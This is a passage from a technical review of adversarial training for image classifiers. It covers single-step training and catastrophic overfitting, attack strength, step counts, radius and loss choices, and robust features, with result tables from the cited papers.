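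Ensemble adversarial training, the remedy in that work, takes some of the training perturbations from other networks whose weights stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken those perturbations by changing the shape of its own loss surface. Networks trained this way resisted transferred attacks better but remained vulnerable to multi-step attacks that used their own gradients.

### A random start, and a sudden collapse

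Wong, Rice and Kolter revived single-step training in 2020 with *Fast is better than free*. Their training attack starts with a random step, takes one sign step of size α, and clips the perturbation to ε, which makes it PGD with K = 1. This method is now called fast adversarial training. With α slightly larger than ε, they reported robustness comparable to that of PGD training, even under strong attacks. Goodwin and colleagues extended the method to perturbations bounded in Euclidean length. Their one-step networks did slightly better than seven-step ones under small test perturbations and worse under large ones, and they considered one-step training a useful approximation.

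But Wong and colleagues also found that a run could go well for many epochs and then lose nearly all its robustness to PGD within one, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. A random start makes this less common but doesn't prevent it. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) retrained more than twenty fast methods with the same network and schedule. The random-start method reached 43.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs. Most of the methods had a standard deviation below one point.

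Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights of a plain FGSM run every 100 batches to track the collapse. Over the 100 batches in which it happened, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two were no longer aligned. From then on the training attack was harmless and the network was in effect training on clean images, which explains the rise in clean accuracy. Accuracy under a three-step attack with steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, so that attack did not reveal the collapse.

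Pan also tested whether the training loss distinguishes a robust network from a collapsed one. He moved the weights in a straight line from a robust running average of recent weights to the collapsed weights, recomputing the attack along the way. The training loss changed by no more than 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD-10 lost 69% to 77% of its value. The loss was no lower at the collapsed weights than at the robust average. So gradient descent may drift to the masked solution because the loss barely penalizes it, not because the loss is lower there.

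The flatness is probably somewhat overstated, though. The benchmark trains with heavily smoothed labels, which keep the loss from falling below about 1.4 for any network. If Pan measured the loss with the same labels, 7.5% of the total loss is a much larger share of the part that training can change.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion explained the collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, also from 2020. The gradients at an image and at a random nearby point stop pointing the same way, so one step no longer comes near the inner maximum. They produced the collapse even in a network with a single convolutional layer, so depth isn't required.

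They also argued that the random start helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. If α equals ε and the starting point is unrelated to the gradient, half of the pixels end at the limit ε and the rest are spread evenly between zero and ε, so the average change is 0.75ε. The linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances, which also explains why the random start stops helping at larger radii.

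### Measuring how far the loss departs from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, had already put a number on this curvature. Their local linearity measure is the largest error of the straight-line approximation over all allowed changes:

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x) |

They trained a large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps of PGD, and estimated γ each time with a separate 50-step search. γ was on the order of 10 with one or two training steps, and on the order of 0.1 with four or more.

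A short calculation shows what these values mean for a single-step attack. The straight-line approximation predicts that FGSM raises the loss by ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, and no allowed change has a higher prediction. Each prediction can be wrong by at most γ, so

loss at the worst allowed change ≤ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ + γ
loss at the FGSM image ≥ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ − γ

The loss that FGSM finds is therefore at most 2γ below the worst case. If γ is 0.1, the gap is at most 0.2, so more steps could raise the loss only slightly. A γ of 10 allows a gap of up to 20, while a network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of 2.3. With a gap that large, the one-step loss gives no useful information about the worst case.

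A single-step attack thus works well against networks trained with four or more steps, but it may be useless against the networks that single-step training tends to produce. This makes it unreliable for training, because its strength depends on a property of the network that single-step training fails to maintain.

Qin and colleagues then tested whether directly enforcing a smooth loss surface during training makes a network robust. They trained on the clean loss plus a penalty on γ and on the size of the predicted increase, leaving out the loss on attacked images. Under their strongest attack the network scored 51.13%, against 48.79% for PGD training and 49.48% for TRADES with the same architecture. Its accuracy fell about three points between their weak attack and their strongest one, while the PGD-trained network's fell eight. The method still needs an inner search to find where the approximation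 is worst, but a short search is enough. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they trained five times faster than with ordinary adversarial training.

### Keeping the surface smooth with one step

If curvature is what defeats a single step, a method that keeps the surface smooth should make single-step training work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign does this by penalizing the angle between the gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. N-FGSM, from 2022, adds larger random noise and doesn't clip the result. NuAT and LIET are more elaborate: NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, while LIET removes label information during training. Pan and Yao measured these results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

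| Training method | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 s |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 1,902 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 s |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 s |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 s |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 s |
| Multi-step PGD, with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 s |

The best single-step methods come within half a point of multi-step training in well under half the time. The fair comparison is with multi-step PGD that uses weight averaging (keeping a running average of the weights), which scored 50.49%, because the single-step methods all used averaging too. Without it, multi-step PGD scored 44.33%. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET slightly exceeded multi-step training, 19.88% to 19.77%. Pan helped develop both LIET and the benchmark, so an independent replication would be useful.

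These results show that good training doesn't need many attack steps, but they are consistent with it needing strong attacks. The remedies make a single step a strong attack by smoothing the network's loss surface, whereas PGD finds strong attacks by taking more steps.

The table also makes single-step training look safer than it is. Pan and Yao tested the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images, so the table doesn't show later collapses. Plain FGSM is listed at 37.28%, for example, but in Pan's runs it collapsed around epoch 20 of 100. Some remedies also still seem to mask gradients. SSAT scored 51.46% under 50 steps of PGD but 38.33% under AutoAttack, a drop of thirteen points, while multi-step training lost less than four.

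Pan's own remedy lets the weights drift but resets them to their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Over four runs, this averaged 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, level with multi-step training. Without the reset, two of the four runs collapsed and the mean was 29.1%. On CIFAR-100, the method reached 27.15% without any resets, compared with 26.90% for multi-step training.

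Pan admits that the true collapse rate could be as high as 53%, even though none of the four runs collapsed. The method also still relies on a ten-step attack, but uses it once per epoch to monitor the network instead of on every batch to train it. This takes much less computation, but someone who never ran a multi-step attack would not know when to reset.

Mehouachi and Jabari connect the collapse to gradients that become concentrated in a few pixels. FGSM moves every pixel equally, however small its gradient. If only 30 of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image had a gradient, all of the same size, the cosine between the gradient and the FGSM step would be about 0.1. In their experiments, the concentration rose sharply just as the collapse began, which fits the explanation but doesn't show which caused the other. Their method moves pixels with small gradients less, and adjusts how much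 less for each image. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, it reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but only after they added a noisy start and a consistency penalty.

All these AutoAttack figures are for a radius of 8/255. Comparisons across radii mostly rely on PGD, which is a weaker test, but they show how much the radius matters. On ImageNet, under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, Mehouachi and Jabari compared their method with published results for three others:

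| Training method | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 38.21% | 25.86% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with random start | 36.86% | 25.12% | 16.49% |
| N-FGSM | 38.07% | 26.28% | 17.12% |
| Mehouachi and Jabari's method | 37.94% | 28.35% | 19.79% |

Plain FGSM needs no remedy at 2/255, where it is marginally the best of the four, but it collapses at 6/255. The linearity account predicts this, since a curved surface departs further from a straight line over a longer distance. A remedy that works at one radius can also fail completely at a larger one. On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues found that a remedy called MultiGrad kept 36.65% accuracy under PGD-10 at 12/255 but 0.00% at 16/255, where N-FGSM still had 29.23%.

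### What the data contribute

The explanations so far attribute the failure to a weak attack and a curved surface, but they leave open why the surface curves. In *Catastrophic Overfitting Can Be Induced with Discriminative Non-robust Features* (2023), Ortiz-Jiménez, de Jorge and colleagues looked for the answer in the images. They added to each training image a faint pattern that depended only on its class. Single-step training then collapsed at much smaller radii than on the original images.

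The pattern is a non-robust feature, meaning that it predicts the label but an attacker can cancel it. The proposed explanation is that the network combines the pattern with the image's robust features, which requires a more strongly curved loss surface, and the single-step attack fails on that surface.

This experiment seriously challenges the view that the training attack alone explains collapse, because the attack stayed the same and only the features in the data changed. It shows that features can cause a collapse, but because the added patterns are artificial, it doesn't show that features cause the collapses seen with ordinary photographs.

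Results on natural data are consistent with the idea. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, N-FGSM with its standard settings reached 48.73% accuracy under PGD-10 on CIFAR-10. On PathMNIST, a set of small images of human tissue, the same settings gave 18.84% under PGD-10 and 1.90% under AutoAttack. Halving the step size raised PGD-10 accuracy on PathMNIST to 37.08% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 to 39.84%. So the best single-step attack for one dataset can be a bad choice for another. PathMNIST differs from CIFAR-10 in several ways, including finer textures and uneven class sizes, and nobody has shown which matters.

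Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, shortens the attack step when the gradient changes quickly between the step's start and end. It reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack on PathMNIST. They chose its constants on PathMNIST, although they present the method as needing no tuning for each dataset. Raising one constant from 0.02 to 0.05 cut its PGD-10 accuracy there from 45.56% to 19.90%. On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, its lead was much smaller, at 18.56% against 17.18% for the next-best method in the comparison.

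The next-best method is AAER, which Lin (2025) describes in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. It penalizes "abnormal" adversarial examples, which have a lower loss than the clean images they came from. These examples become more common as a collapse begins, and Lin reports that suppressing them prevents the collapse. On PathMNIST, however, AAER scored 1.89% under AutoAttack, no better than N-FGSM.

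Lin also attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts", which let a network classify the single-step examples correctly but give no protection against other attacks. Lin disrupts these shortcuts by perturbing the weights during training. Like Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, Lin explains the collapse by what the network learns. A weak attack makes the shortcut possible, but whether a network learns it also depends on the data.

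## What a stronger training attack adds

A training attack that is too weak can leave a network with no robustness at all. Once the attack is strong enough to prevent this, the attack explanation predicts that further strengthening should keep helping, though by less and less as the attack approaches the worst allowed change. Testing this prediction takes some care, because researchers use "stronger" for four different changes to the attack:

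- taking more steps
- using a better loss or optimizer, so that each step achieves more
- enlarging the radius ε
- adjusting the attack to each image, so that some images get a harder attack than others

Only more steps and a better loss or optimizer make an attack stronger in the sense used so far. A larger radius changes the threat model, and adjusting the attack to each image often weakens it on many of them.

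### More steps

The best controlled evidence on the number of steps is the experiment of Gowal and colleagues, which varied it from 1 to 16. They used a Wide ResNet, a common type of image network, with 36 million parameters. For each setting they trained two networks, saved each one when it did best on held-out images under a 40-step attack, and ran their full suite of attacks on the better of the two. They did all this once with only the CIFAR-10 training images and once with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labelled:

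| Attack steps in training | Step size | Robust accuracy, CIFAR-10 only | Robust accuracy, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 33.48% | 41.79% |
| 2 | 5/255 | 47.75% | 53.93% |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 47.91% | 55.49% |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 50.05% | 57.93% |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 51.31% | 58.87% |

The second step is by far the most valuable, adding 12 to 14 points. Going from two steps to sixteen adds another 3.6 points without the extra images and 4.9 with them. The one-step networks would probably have no robustness if Gowal and colleagues had not saved them before they collapsed.

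The extra images improve robust accuracy more than additional attack steps do. At any given number of steps, they add between 6.2 and 8.3 points. Training with two steps and the extra images gives 53.93%, 2.6 points more than sixteen steps without them. The two-step network also has higher clean accuracy, 92.34% against 85.90%.

The more robust network probably also took less computation to train, about a third as much by a rough count. The runs with extra images processed about 20 million images in total, and the others about 10 million. But a two-step attack plus the weight update takes three passes through the network per image, while a sixteen-step attack plus the update takes seventeen.

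So beyond two steps, attack strength was not the main limit on robustness in this setting. It still mattered with the extra images, since going from two steps to sixteen improved robustness more with them than without them.

Part of the gain from extra steps may also come from the greater distance they cover, because the attacks of one, two and four steps were too short to cross the allowed range. From a random start, these attacks would leave more than a third of the pixels short of the limit even if the gradient's sign never changed. That share falls to about a tenth with eight steps and to zero with ten.

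Going from two steps to four, with the total distance unchanged, added 0.16 points without the extra images, which is well within the noise, and 1.56 points with them. Going from four steps to eight, which also increased the total distance, added 2.1 points without the extra images and 2.4 with them. A four-step attack with larger steps might therefore have done better than 47.91%. (Gowal and colleagues' text gives the 2.1-point gain as 2.59, which doesn't match their table.)

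It is less clear that using more than ten steps helps. Sixteen steps added about half a point in both settings, roughly twice the standard deviation between repeated runs. The comparison also slightly favours sixteen steps, since the ten-step figure is an average of ten runs and the sixteen-step figure is presumably the better of two. Gowal and colleagues conclude in their appendix that stronger attacks yield more robust networks with diminishing returns, but they write in a footnote to the main text that going beyond seven steps brought no significant improvement. A gain this small is consistent with both statements. Weight averaging added 1.41 points without extra images and required no additional attack steps, while going from ten steps to sixteen takes about one and a half times as much computation in training.

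The returns diminish because ten steps already find nearly all the adversarial examples that a longer attack of the same kind would find. In *A²*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. The network's accuracy was 60.22% under ten steps of PGD, 59.64% under twenty and 59.49% under a hundred. A training attack that closed the gap between ten and a hundred steps would succeed on fewer than one additional image in a hundred.

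### Two large steps instead of seven

Two years before this experiment, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, had questioned whether stronger training attacks help at all. They trained one CIFAR-10 network against seven steps of 2/255, the setting of Mądry and colleagues, and another against two steps of 8/255. They then tested both with increasingly strong attacks:

| Test attack | Trained with seven small steps | Trained with two large steps |
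|---|---|---|
| One step | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Two steps of 8/255 | 53.0% | 53.2% |
| Seven steps of 2/255 | 51.2% | 50.5% |
| 20 steps of 2/255 | 47.6% | 46.7% |
| 100 steps of 2/255 | 47.2% | 46.2% |

The network trained with two steps falls further behind the other as the test gets harder, and against a 100-step attack it scores one point lower. The true gap could be larger, because no test used a margin loss or an attack without gradients. Wang and Zhang still describe the two networks as about equally robust and suggest that stronger training attacks may not be needed.

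The two training attacks were also closer in strength than their step counts suggest. On either network, the seven-step attack lowers accuracy by only two or three points more than the two-step one. Two steps of 8/255 can move any pixel from one limit to the other, which seven steps of 2/255 cannot quite do. This may be why Wang and Zhang's two-step network was only a point behind the seven-step one, while the two-step network of Gowal and colleagues, with steps of 5/255, was 2.3 points behind their eight-step one. The experiments therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found two steps slightly worse and Wang and Zhang considered the difference negligible.

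Wang and Zhang then proposed a more doubtful idea, that small gradients themselves make a network robust. Adversarially trained networks have much smaller gradients with respect to the pixels (the squared length averaged 3.8, against 395 for an undefended network). They reasoned that if gradients are tiny, gradient-based attacks will fail however many steps they take. That is true, but such attacks can also fail when a network masks its gradients without being robust.

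Wang and Zhang's full method trains on a one-step attack aimed at the most probable wrong class, and also perturbs the label. In its simplest case, the label perturbation is the same as label smoothing, which can make a network look robust to cross-entropy attacks when it isn't. Wang and Zhang reported 63.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD, against 47.2% for seven-step training. But RobustBench lists the network for their method at 29.35% under AutoAttack, against 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. This result removes the main evidence for Wang and Zhang's theory, though it doesn't apply to the two-step network in the table, which was trained with ordinary labels and isn't listed on RobustBench.

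### When fewer steps are disastrous

On ImageNet, the cost of using fewer steps can be anything from a few points to all of a network's robustness. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer network with 5, 10, 20 or 30 attack steps at a radius of 16/255, and tested it with 2,000 steps. They repeated this for several ways of combining attacked images with clean ones:

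| Attack steps in training | Attacked images only | Attacked and clean images | Attacked and clean, with logit pairing | Attacked and clean, normalized separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 39.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% | 38.3% |
| 20 | 38.2% | 13.6% | 19.2% | 34.1% |
| 10 | 36.8% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 32.8% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 31.2% |

Cutting the training attack from thirty steps to five lowered the network's robustness by 3.3 points when it trained only on attacked images, but removed all of its robustness when it trained on attacked and clean images together. Logit pairing, an additional loss that encourages similar outputs for a clean image and its attacked copy, did not prevent this.

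Xie and Yuille trace the problem to batch normalization, a standard layer that rescales a network's activations using the mean and variance of the current batch of images. They suggest that the statistics of clean and attacked images differ too much for a shared mean and variance to suit either. When they gave each kind of image its own normalization layers, the network kept most of its robustness even with five steps.

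The logit-pairing networks also show that a weak test can hide the benefit of a strong training attack. Under a ten-step test, the network trained with ten attack steps scored 47.3% and the one trained with thirty scored 48.8%, so the additional steps seemed to add only 1.5 points. Under a 2,000-step test, the networks scored 3.3% and 23.0%, a gap of 19.7 points. Xie and Yuille also varied the optimizer, the learning rate, the attack's starting point and the network's depth, but none of these mattered nearly as much as the number of steps in the training attack.

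This is good evidence for the attack explanation, but mainly for the part about masking. A stronger attack makes a large difference when the training setup makes it easy for a network to defeat a weak attack without becoming robust, and a difference of only a few points otherwise. Changing the setup also helped more than adding steps. Training with five steps on attacked images alone gave 35.9%, fifteen points more than training with thirty steps on a mixture.

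The absolute figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the test attack pushed each image towards one randomly chosen class out of a thousand, which is harder than causing any mistake at all. Xie and Yuille also found that mixing in clean images did not cause this problem at a radius of 8/255, so the result also depends on the radius.

### A larger radius

Training at a larger radius than the one used for testing looks like an easy way to gain a safety margin. Gowal and colleagues tried it for both standard adversarial training and TRADES, always testing at 8/255:

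| Training radius | Standard, CIFAR-10 only | Standard, with extra images | TRADES, CIFAR-10 only | TRADES, with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 50.80% | 58.41% | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| 8.8/255 | 51.65% | 58.72% | 52.80% | 59.21% |
| 9.6/255 | 51.81% | 58.77% | 52.50% | 58.64% |

Without extra images, a 20% larger radius added a full point to standard training, bringing it level with TRADES at the normal radius. With extra images, it added about a third of a point. TRADES gained a little from the larger radius without extra images and lost 0.8 points with them. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the larger radius works by trading clean accuracy for robust accuracy, and that TRADES has less to gain because it already does this through its weight β.

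The linear example shows how a larger radius can do harm. Suppose the input has an additional coordinate of value 0.25. The real attacker can move it by 0.2, so it still adds at least 0.05 to the margin. But if the training attack can move coordinates by 0.3, this coordinate appears to reduce the margin, and training gives it a weight of zero even though it is useful against the real attacker. More attack steps at a radius of 0.2 would never cause this mistake, because they bring the training attack closer to the real one.

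In deep networks, the damage becomes severe at large radii. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at training radii from about 8/255 to 38/255. Robust accuracy at a test radius of 8/255 rose slightly with the training radius, then dropped sharply once the training radius exceeded about 15/255.

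### A different loss for the attack

Running the same attack for more steps finds few additional errors, but an attack with a different loss can find considerably more. Xu and colleagues found that the network with 59.49% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD had 57.07% under the C&W attack, which uses a margin loss. This might suggest that training should use a margin loss too.

Gowal and colleagues found that this backfires by causing gradient masking, and extra images didn't fix the problem:

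| Loss on the weights | Loss the attack maximizes | 40-step test | Full suite | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 61.46% | 58.41% | 3.05 |
| Cross-entropy | Margin | 61.53% | 55.18% | 6.35 |
| Cross-entropy | KL divergence | 59.49% | 56.89% | 2.60 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 61.25% | 58.98% | 2.27 |
| TRADES | Margin | 61.37% | 57.82% | 3.55 |
| TRADES | KL divergence | 61.11% | 59.45% | 1.66 |

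Whichever loss was used to update the weights, training with the margin attack gave the highest score on the 40-step test, which also uses the margin loss, but the largest drop under the full suite. An attack that is very good for testing can therefore be poor for training, because a network in training can adapt to the attack by masking its gradients and a finished network cannot. Gowal and colleagues didn't establish why the margin loss makes masking easier.

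#### The argument for a non-zero-sum game

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* that the usual inner loss is wrong in principle. Ordinary adversarial training is a zero-sum game, in which the attack maximizes the same loss that the weights are trained to minimize. The real aim is to reduce the number of wrong answers, but that number changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Training therefore uses cross-entropy, which (suitably scaled) is never smaller than the error it replaces.

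This substitution is sound for the weights, since lowering an upper bound on the error pushes the error down. But the attack tries to raise the error, and raising an upper bound doesn't have to do that. In their example, the network chooses among ten classes and the attack chooses between two perturbations. Perturbation A gives the right class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the rest 10% each. Perturbation B gives the right class 49% and one wrong class 51%. Only B fools the network, but the cross-entropy is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy chooses A.

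They propose to give the two sides different objectives. The weights still minimize cross-entropy at the attacked image x + δ\*, but the attack now solves

(j\*, δ\*) = arg max over j ≠ y and δ in S of [ z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) ]

where z_j is the logit of class j and y is the correct class. If this maximum is positive, δ\* fools the network. If it is zero or negative, no allowed change does. Maximizing the margin is therefore equivalent to maximizing the error itself, with the advantage that the margin has a gradient. Their algorithm, BETA (for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate attack towards every wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 that means nine attacks per image instead of one, and on ImageNet it would mean 999.

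The mathematics is right, but it doesn't fully support the claim by Robey and colleagues that the usual approach "voids all guarantees". With ten classes, the network's answer must be correct if the correct class has a probability above one half, or equivalently a cross-entropy below 0.69. It must be wrong if that probability is below one tenth, that is, if the cross-entropy is above 2.30. So if the true maximum of the cross-entropy is below 0.69, no allowed change can fool the network, and the usual guarantee holds. The attack can choose the wrong perturbation only when the maximum lies between the two thresholds. (With two classes the thresholds coincide and the problem disappears.) BETA's own guarantee also requires the exact maximum, which gradient steps on a deep network don't reliably find.

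The experiments only partly support the argument. Robey and colleagues report that BETA matches AutoAttack when they use it to test robust CIFAR-10 networks, which fits the general success of margin losses in testing. For training, they claim robustness only comparable to standard methods. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), likewise calls the result "competitive". If the wrong inner loss had been limiting adversarial training, correcting it should have raised robust accuracy.

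The results of Gowal and colleagues are even less encouraging. They trained the weights with cross-entropy and used a margin loss for the attack, as Robey and colleagues recommend, and this scored two to three points lower than using cross-entropy for both. However, they ran a single attack that targets whichever wrong class scores highest at each step, while BETA attacks every class separately. This difference may matter, because BETA is less likely to get stuck on a poor choice. Comparing the two directly under the same strong test would settle whether attacking each class separately is enough to prevent masking.

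The one clear benefit Robey and colleagues report is that BETA avoids robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images late in training while still rising on training images. They take this as evidence that the usual inner loss causes robust overfitting. Even if they are right, the practical benefit is limited, because stopping training early also avoids most of this drop.

### Milder attacks

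Zhang, Xu and colleagues recommend training with a weaker attack. Ordinary PGD keeps increasing the loss after the network misclassifies an image, and can push the image's internal activations deep into another class's region. They argue that the network then has to fit classes that are too mixed to separate, which lowers accuracy on clean images and can make training fail.

Friendly adversarial training instead looks for the perturbation with the lowest loss among those that make the network misclassify the image with some confidence. In practice, it runs PGD and stops τ steps after the first misclassification. The attack runs for the full number of steps, as in ordinary PGD, if τ equals that number or the network never misclassifies the image. Early in training, most images need only a step or two, and the attack automatically gets longer as the network becomes harder to fool.

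The friendly attack is milder than ordinary PGD when measured by the loss it reaches, but just as strong when measured by the number of images it breaks. From the same starting point, it follows the same path as ordinary PGD, so it breaks every image that ordinary PGD breaks, but it stops sooner. Its success in training would be compatible with the attack explanation if what matters is finding a wrong answer where one exists, as Robey and colleagues also maintain.

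With two small networks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that robust accuracy rose with τ up to about 2 and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling. With larger networks, they compared their method with published results for the standard ones:

| Training method | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
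| Friendly, 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES, 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES, 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the normal radius, friendly training improved clean accuracy by about two points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. It also allowed training at twice that radius, where ordinary PGD training fails. The larger radius seems to add four points to the robustness of standard training under PGD attack, but the gain is less than two points under C&W, and TRADES gains no robustness.

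AutoAttack results are consistent with the less flattering figures. On RobustBench, friendly training has 53.51% robust accuracy and TRADES has 53.08%, with the same architecture and similar clean accuracy. The leaderboard lists a radius of 7.9/255 for TRADES, so even that small difference is hard to interpret. Pushing images far past the decision boundary therefore seems to add little robustness, and an attack that stops earlier saves computation and preserves some clean accuracy. The friendly attack stops early only after it has made the model misclassify the image, so these results don't show that weak attacks are good for training.

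### Learned attackers

If no single setting of steps and step size suits every image, a learned attack might choose better than a person can. In *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, Xiong and Hsieh (2020) first tested whether choosing the step size better would improve training. They trained two networks on MNIST digits with ten-step PGD, one with a fixed step size and the other with a line search, which starts with a large step and halves it until the loss rises enough. The line search raised accuracy from 87.33% to 88.71% under ordinary PGD, and from 86.09% to 88.00% under PGD with a line search. Nothing else about training changed, so this is direct evidence that a better optimizer can help, although the dataset is easy and the networks weren't evaluated with a test like AutoAttack.

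A line search at every step takes too long for regular use, so Xiong and Hsieh trained a 120-parameter recurrent network to turn each pixel's gradient into a step. The network trains alongside the classifier, and they report consistent improvements over PGD for both standard adversarial training and TRADES.

A², the method of Xu and colleagues, chooses from a larger set of operations. At each of ten steps, it selects one of seven, including sign steps, steps with momentum, random noise and doing nothing, and it blends several step sizes. A small attention mechanism makes these choices for each image and is trained to maximize the classifier's loss. A² adds little training time, increasing an epoch with AWP from 920 to 970 seconds.

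On finished networks, ten steps of A² are about as strong as twenty steps of PGD, which makes the gains from training with it surprisingly large. These are the AutoAttack results that Xu and colleagues report for a WideResNet-34-10, a network with 34 layers and ten times the usual width:

| Base method | With its usual attack | With A² | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.04% | 48.36% | 1.32 |
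| TRADES | 53.08% | 55.03% | 1.95 |
| MART | 51.10% | 52.38% | 1.28 |
| AWP | 54.04% | 54.86% | 0.82 |

In Gowal and colleagues' experiment, going from ten steps to sixteen added half a point. An attack equivalent to about twenty steps should not add two points through strength alone, so something else probably contributes. It could be the variety of the attacks, which PGD with fixed settings lacks.

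The baselines may also be weak. RobustBench lists AWP at 56.17% with the same architecture and no extra data, which is two points above the figure Xu and colleagues give for AWP and 1.3 points above their result with A². Their baseline for standard training also looks odd. Its clean accuracy and its accuracy under a one-step attack are identical to those that Zhang, Xu and colleagues quote for a 32-layer network, but its accuracy under 20 steps of PGD is almost seven points higher.

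Xu and colleagues also compared the two attacks on a smaller network, using the same settings for both, and the gain on CIFAR-10 was much smaller. The best checkpoint from standard adversarial training scored 52.79% against PGD-20 when trained with the usual attack and 52.96% when trained with A². On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the score rose from 53.36% to 56.76%. The benefit may therefore depend on how well PGD's default settings already suit a dataset, since people have tuned those settings on CIFAR-10 for years.

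Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *LAS-AT*, go further and let a second network, the strategy network, choose the number of steps, the step size and the radius for each image. This network cannot learn by ordinary backpropagation, because choosing a whole number of steps has no gradient, so it learns by trial and error from a reward. The reward has three parts:

- the classifier's loss on the attacked image
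- how well the classifier resists a standard ten-step attack after one weight update on that image
- how well the classifier handles the clean image after the same update

Only the loss on the attacked image rewards a stronger attack in the usual sense. The other two parts reward attacks that help the classifier learn something useful, whether or not they approach the worst case. Because the strategy network also controls the radius, LAS-AT combines all the meanings of "stronger" except a better loss, so any gain can't be attributed to attack strength alone.

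The gain from the learned attack is hard to measure because LAS-AT is added to an existing training method, and its score depends on that method. With the WideResNet-34-10 and no extra images, RobustBench lists LAS-AT at 56.26%, which is 3.2 points above TRADES but only 0.09 above AWP, which used ordinary ten-step PGD. The leaderboard doesn't list which method this entry builds on. If it is AWP, the learned attack added almost nothing, and if it is a plainer method, the learned attack helped about as much as AWP's weight perturbation. With a much larger network, LAS-AT has 57.61%. Gowal and colleagues reached 57.20% with the same architecture using TRADES, a running average of the weights, a smoother activation function and an ordinary ten-step attack.

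## Robust features: evidence that adversarial training changes what a network learns

Strengthening an already adequate training attack adds only a few points of robust accuracy, so the features a network learns may matter more. The best-known evidence for this comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues built training images meant to contain only the features that a robust network uses. They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without adversarial attacks, and it became partly robust.

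### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define their terms for two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean zero and variance one over the data. S is again the set of allowed changes.

- A feature is ρ-useful if E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so that it correlates with the label.
- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if E[ min over δ in S of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so that it still correlates with the label after the worst allowed change.
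- A useful, non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ well above zero, but isn't γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the earlier linear example, every coordinate has usefulness ρ = 1 after scaling. Under attack, the strong coordinate's usefulness drops to 0.8, and each weak coordinate's drops to −1. So a non-robust feature can predict the label well, but an attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

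The definitions include some features they were not meant to cover. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that adding a useless, easily changed pattern to a robust feature can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust. They argue that their experiments rule this case out, because networks trained on such combinations would not do well on new images.

### Training on images rebuilt from a robust network

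Nobody can list the features of a deep network in advance, so Ilyas and colleagues used a robust network to select them. On CIFAR-10, the procedure was:

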